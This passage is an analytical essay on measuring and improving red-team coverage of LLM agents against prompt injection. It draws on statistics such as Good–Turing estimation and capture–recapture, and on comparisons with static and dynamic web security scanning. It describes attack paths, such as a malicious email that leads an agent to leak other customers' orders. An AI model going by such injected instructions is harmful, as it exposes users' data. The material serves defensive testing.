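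Using both tools gives 100% coverage on each axis but leaves 165 combinations untried. A tester could reach 100% on both axes with 34 tests by using a new technique in each test and rotating through the eight paths, but this would try only 12.5% of the combinations. A report that gives a separate coverage figure for each axis can therefore look complete when most combinations are untested.

A 95% chance of catching an attack that works one time in twenty takes 59 runs per cell, or 16,048 across the whole grid. It usually makes more sense to try every technique on the most dangerous paths and a varied selection on the others. Some combinations may be impossible, such as a technique that needs several turns of conversation on a path that accepts only one email. The tester can remove these from the total but should list them.

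### When the total is unknown

The 272 combinations include only the paths and techniques the tester already knows. A new technique would add eight combinations, and a newly discovered path would add 34. If the agent really had 12 paths, the mapping tool's surface coverage would be 67% instead of 100%.

Statisticians have a method for judging how much a random search has missed. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Biologists can use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they haven't seen. For a red team, each distinct vulnerability plays the part of a species. If n runs find f₁ vulnerabilities exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

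chance that the next run finds a new vulnerability ≈ f₁/n.

If we set aside each of the n runs in turn, the vulnerability it found is new relative to the other runs only when it appeared exactly once. This is true of f₁ runs, so the next run should have about an f₁/n chance of finding something new.

Suppose 1,000 random runs find 20 vulnerabilities, eight of which appear only once. The next run then has roughly a 0.8% chance of finding a new one. The number left is still unknown, because that chance could come from a single vulnerability that turns up in 0.8% of runs or from 80 that each turn up in 0.01%. If no run succeeds, f₁ and the estimate are both zero, so the 3/n bound is a safer guide.

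The method assumes that every run is an independent draw with the same chances, and adaptive tools violate that assumption. A tool that exploits its successes might repeat each of the eight rare attacks, leaving no singletons. The estimate would then fall to zero even though the tool had explored nothing new. A tool that avoids everything it has already found would tend to produce more singletons and could raise the estimate. AutoPI's sweep isn't random either, because it works through the sub-techniques in a fixed order and stops when one succeeds.

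A tester can get around this by reserving part of the budget for a separate random sample. The tester would fix the attacker's instructions, pick paths and techniques at random, and keep the tool from learning between runs. The estimate would then be valid for that attacker and that grid, though a better attacker might still find more.

Random sampling doesn't solve the problem of unmapped paths. The chat-only tool could run a million times, bring its Good–Turing estimate close to zero, and still leave five of the eight paths untested.

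Two independent maps give a rough idea of how many paths both testers missed. Suppose one tester finds eight paths, another finds six, and four appear on both maps. The second tester found half of the first tester's paths, so a reasonable guess is that the second tester's six paths are half of the total, which would then be 12. The two maps contain ten different paths, which leaves about two undiscovered.

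Biologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. It tends to underestimate the total when some paths are more obvious than others, because both testers will find the obvious ones. It is more useful if the testers work from different evidence, for example if one reads configuration files and the other watches side effects.

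## The comparison with static and dynamic application security testing

Fogel compares the move to reconnaissance-driven testing to what Fogel describes as the industry's earlier move from static scanning to dynamic, runtime-aware testing in ordinary software security. In this comparison, fixed prompt lists correspond to static scanners, and reconnaissance-driven agent tests correspond to dynamic ones.

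### Static, dynamic and interactive testing

Static application security testing (SAST) analyses a program's code without running it. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), from the US standards institute NIST, compares a static scanner to a person reviewing the code. A simple scanner searches for functions that programmers should no longer use, while a more advanced one can show which data values would lead to a fault.

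Dynamic application security testing (DAST) attacks a running application and examines its responses. *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (Doupé, Cova and Vigna, 2010) divides a typical web scanner into three modules. A crawler follows links to find pages and input fields, an attacker module submits inputs that might trigger a flaw, and an analysis module checks the responses for signs of success. The scanner doesn't need the source code, but it can test only the parts of the application it reaches.

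Interactive application security testing (IAST) observes a running application from inside during a test. *SAST vs. DAST vs. IAST*, by the web scanner vendor Invicti, calls it a catch-all category for everything between static and dynamic testing. Contrast Security, which sells IAST, describes it as instrumentation, meaning extra code that records what the application does.

Suppose text typed into a login form can become part of a database command, a flaw known as SQL injection. A SAST tool would look for the line of code that puts the login name into the command. A DAST tool would submit a name containing a quotation mark and look for a database error in the response. An IAST tool would record the command the application sent to the database.

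The number of false positives in dynamic testing depends on the analysis module. Black and colleagues say that dynamic testing produces few, if any, but one scanner in the 2010 study raised at least 215 on a single small website, mostly because it mistook ordinary links and its own inputs for leaked file paths.

### Two meanings of "static"

"Static" in SAST means that the program doesn't run, whereas a static prompt list is one whose prompts don't change. A tool that sends such a list to a live model and checks the replies is doing a dynamic test. Black and colleagues include tests designed to catch previous bugs under dynamic analysis, and a list of old jailbreaks used for regression testing serves that purpose.

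A fixed prompt list has more in common with a signature-based scanner, which checks a system for known flaws. *SecuBat* (2006) describes two of these, Nikto and Nessus, as valuable in an audit but largely unable to find unknown vulnerabilities. Scanners that look for general types of flaw can have a similar limitation. *Toss a Fault to Your Witcher* (Trickel, Pagani and colleagues, 2023) criticises black-box web scanners for relying on manually curated lists of inputs, which limit how much the scanners explore and can make them miss flaws. Fogel's complaint about prompt lists therefore also applies to many dynamic tools.

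The true counterpart of SAST is an analysis of an agent's tool code, permissions and configuration without running the agent. Cui's study analysed the code in 67 repositories this way. AgentLens, AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer combine static and dynamic analysis by analysing code before they run the agent. If these tools belong to the third generation, that generation includes more static analysis than the first.

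| Method for ordinary software | Closest counterpart for agents |
|---|---|
| SAST | Analysing tool code, permissions and configuration |
| Signature-based scanner | Replaying a fixed prompt list |
| Fuzzer that learns from results | Adaptive attack |
| Web crawler | Mapping by asking the agent and watching side effects |
| IAST | Attacking the agent while recording its tool calls |

DAST is the advanced stage in Fogel's comparison, but another vendor treats it as the established method. Invicti's *Agentic offensive security* (2026) describes DAST as a systematic crawl that follows a method engineers determined in advance, and contrasts it with AI agents that decide what to investigate next. The post is mainly about using AI to attack ordinary applications, not about attacking AI. Invicti sells both DAST and an agent-based service built on it, so its account suits its products too.

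### Neither method replaced the other

The history is less orderly than the analogy suggests. *Web Application Security Assessment by Fault Injection and Behavior Monitoring* (2003) presents WAVES, a dynamic tool that tested running web applications. Yao-Wen Huang, one of its creators, published a paper on static analysis of web code the following year. Two papers can't establish which method came first overall.

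Researchers soon combined the two. Saner, released in 2008, used static analysis to find faulty input checks and then ran tests to remove false alarms. A year later, Halfond and colleagues used static analysis to give a black-box scanner a better list of the application's inputs. *Enemy of the State* (Doupé, Cavedon and colleagues, 2012) still described static analysis as the main technique for detecting vulnerabilities automatically, often combined with dynamic analysis.

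NIST's minimum standard calls for both static and dynamic testing. Developers should start with threat modelling, scan the code for common bugs and stored passwords, and then run the program on several kinds of test, including tests based on old bugs, fuzzing and, for web services, a web scanner. The *Application Security Testing Buyers Guide* (2023) from GSA, the US government's purchasing agency, also covers static (SAST), dynamic (DAST) and interactive (IAST) testing. In a submission to NIST, Contrast Security objected to making teams run several tools with overlapping rules and argued for more use of IAST.

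If agent testing followed the same pattern, teams would keep their prompt lists, add mapped tests and continue scanning the agent's ordinary code. Black and colleagues say machine learning code needs specialised testing in addition to the minimum standard. Their guidance leaves out configuration files and permissions, which they call vital, so a team could follow all of it and still miss the database account in Fogel's example, which can read every customer's orders.

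### The reply about context

Fogel could answer that the analogy is about context rather than a literal match between techniques. On this reading, a static scanner doesn't account for how a company has deployed the program, just as a prompt list doesn't account for which tools the agent has. Both can find real faults but miss a dangerous combination that exists only in the running system. The post's wording supports this reading, since Fogel writes that static tools did find bugs but blames "coverage without context" for leaving the riskiest paths untested.

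This version of the analogy is reasonable, and it fits Fogel's case for testing through the real interface particularly well, because only a test of the running product includes how the product trims a conversation or displays a reply.

But running a system doesn't automatically provide context. A tool can attack a live agent for days without discovering that the agent reads email, which someone may learn just by opening its configuration file. Web security researchers have gathered evidence of this problem by measuring what dynamic scanners miss when they can't navigate an application.

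### Eleven scanners and sixteen flaws

For the 2010 study, Doupé, Cova and Vigna built a photo-sharing website called WackoPicko and planted 16 flaws in it. They ran 11 scanners, some of which cost tens of thousands of dollars, in three configurations. In the first, a scanner got only the address of the home page. In the second, it also got a username and password or a recorded login. In the third, a person first visited the vulnerable pages through the scanner.

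No scanner found eight of the flaws in any configuration. A group of students with average security skills found 15 of the 16.

The effect of reaching a page is especially clear for one cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw, which let an attacker's text run as code in another person's browser. The flaw was behind a form made with Flash, an old format for interactive content. None of the 11 scanners found it in the first two configurations, but six did after a person had shown them the page. Those six already had a suitable attack but had not reached the page on their own.

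Sending more attacks did not necessarily find more flaws. The scanner N-Stalker requested many of the vulnerable pages more than a thousand times and took six hours, while another scanner, Burp, took 74 seconds. Each found six of the 16 flaws.

Doupé and colleagues argue that a scanner might find a flaw even if its attacks are weak, but is certain to miss one it can't reach. In their tests, scanners also often reached a flaw and still failed to report it. On the test site, anyone could view another user's profile by changing a number in the web address. Three scanners changed the number, and one of them used a value that worked, but none reported a problem because they couldn't tell which pages should require a login. Another scanner, WebInspect, planted working attack code in a photo comment but didn't report the flaw.

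A third missed flaw let a customer apply the same coupon repeatedly until an order cost nothing. A scanner would need to know the shop's rules to recognise this as a fault. An agent's refund tool poses the same problem, since a map can show that the agent can issue refunds but not which customers are entitled to one.

### A crawler that tracks state

Some parts of a web application appear only after a particular action. A checkout page, for example, may require an item in the cart, and a scanner that clicks "log out" may lose access to pages that require a login. In 2012, Doupé and colleagues built a crawler that infers these state changes from outside the application.

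The crawler makes a request, continues through the site and later repeats the request. If the page now has different links, the crawler infers that a request in between changed the application's state. It then estimates which request was responsible, giving more weight to recent ones and those that submit data. It builds a model of the application's states from many such observations, which lets the scanner return to the right state before each test.

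The researchers took the new scanner's attack modules from an existing scanner, w3af, so comparing the two mostly isolates the effect of better crawling. The table shows how much more of each application's code each scanner ran than Wget, a simple program for downloading websites, did.

| Application | w3af, extra code run | State-aware scanner, extra code run | w3af, real flaws | State-aware scanner, real flaws |
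|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallery | 16% | 16% | 0 | 0 |
| phpBB 2 | 1% | 38% | 1 | 3 |
| phpBB 3 | 16% | 115% | 0 | 0 |
| SCARF | 22% | 67% | 0 | 1 |
| Vanilla Forums | 1% | 31% | 0 | 0 |
| WackoPicko 2 | 101% | 242% | 5 | 5 |
| WordPress 2 | 12% | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| WordPress 3 | 9% | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The state-aware scanner ran more code in all eight applications, but the gain ranged from less than half a percentage point to 141 points. It found more real flaws in only two. In SCARF, software for managing conferences, it found a flaw on the comment page that w3af missed because w3af had logged itself out before testing it. On WackoPicko, where the gain in coverage was largest, both scanners found five flaws. Some of the results showing no flaws may be correct, since nobody knows how many flaws of these types the real applications contained.

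### Black Widow

*Black Widow* (Eriksson, Pellegrino and Sabelfeld, 2021) went further by also tracking how data moves between pages. The scanner operates buttons and menus as well as links, and records the steps that lead to each page so that it can repeat them. It also enters a unique, harmless string in every input field. If the string later appears on another page, the scanner has found a path from a source to a sink, and it attacks that pair.

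The researchers tested Black Widow and seven other tools on ten web applications. Black Widow found 25 distinct XSS flaws, including all those the other tools found. The second-best tool found seven.

Eriksson and colleagues then examined why Black Widow had found each of the 25 flaws. Sixteen required at least one of its three main abilities. Tracking data between pages contributed to 13, repeating a sequence of steps to nine, and modelling forms together with page events to four. These counts come from the researchers' analysis of each case, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that switched the abilities off one at a time.

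One of the 16 was the photo-comment flaw that every scanner had failed to report in 2010. The scanner has to post a comment and then approve it on a preview page. If it visits any other page before approving the comment, the comment is lost. Another scanner, Arachni, planted its attack there but didn't recognise the result. Black Widow succeeded because it could complete the steps and track its text to the page where it appeared.

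Six of the 25 flaws were previously unknown, but Black Widow found all six using an administrator's account, and the developers of WordPress didn't accept the two in their software as vulnerabilities because they were hard to exploit. High coverage didn't guarantee findings in this study either. A scanner called Skipfish ran a large share of WordPress's code but found no XSS flaws there.

### What crawling suggests about mapping agents

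These studies support Fogel's main point that testers should find out what a system connects to. They also suggest that a map of the system should include more than a list of tools. For example, a support agent might be able to issue a refund only after the customer has logged in and the agent has looked up an order. The map should record those steps so that a tester can repeat them before each attack.

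Testers could adapt Black Widow's method of tracking data by putting an invented order number in a test email and searching for it in the agent's tool calls, tickets, stored memories and outgoing messages. Finding the number in a Slack channel would confirm a link from email to Slack, but its absence would not rule out a link, because the model might have left the number out of a summary.

The 2012 comparison is also fairly close to the controlled experiment that the agent studies lack, because the scanners used the same attack modules and differed mainly in how they explored the application. Its uneven results are a reason to expect mapping to help some agents far more than others. An agent with many tools and shared data stores may have many hidden paths, while a chatbot that only answers questions from one public document has few. But this is an argument by analogy, so we can't use the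 size of the gains on websites to predict the size of the gains on agents.

A web page has to give the browser its links and forms, even if a program generates them only after a click, but an agent doesn't have to show its tools to anyone. This makes agents harder to explore, so access to configuration files is probably even more valuable than it is for websites.

### Where the parallel breaks down

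Some web attacks depend on a few special characters, so several scanners in the 2010 study saved time by first submitting characters such as quotation marks and angle brackets. They tried a full set of XSS attacks only if the page returned those characters unchanged. No equally quick check exists for prompt injection, because an ordinary sentence can carry the attack. Web developers can also use frameworks that keep page structure and user content separate, whereas a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text.

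Random behaviour undermines the crawling method. The 2012 crawler relies on the same request in the same state getting the same response, so it treats a different response as a change of state. An agent may word its answer differently every time, which the crawler could mistake for a change of state. Skipfish had the opposite problem on SCARF's comment page. It skipped the page because the responses seemed to vary at random, when Skipfish's own inputs were changing them. An agent's responses can vary for both reasons at once. To tell whether the state had changed, a tester would have to repeat each request several times and compare the tool calls as well as the wording.

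Static analysis can also establish less when an agent chooses its own tools. The code may show only that the model *can* call the database tool, so the tester has to run the agent to find out whether it will call it after reading a particular email.

Software flaws and jailbreaks also require different repairs. In the 2012 tests, Skipfish found 15 real flaws in Vanilla Forums, and a developer could fix 14 of them by correcting a single mistake on an error page. A jailbreak usually can't be traced to a faulty line of code, and a model trained to resist one wording may still be vulnerable to another.

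Many agent failures, however, have a conventional fix. If the support agent's database account can read every customer's orders, an engineer can restrict the account. The agent may still fall for the same prompt, but it can no longer obtain other customers' orders through that account. This is a strong practical reason to test tools and permissions as well as the model, because engineers can often fix faults there permanently.

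For faults that take longer to fix, Fogel recommends temporary controls that don't require a new software release. If an attacker can trick an agent into querying a database with another user's ID, the team could block the database tool, require approval for each query or filter suspicious inputs. Blocking the tool removes a useful function, and a filter can stop legitimate requests.
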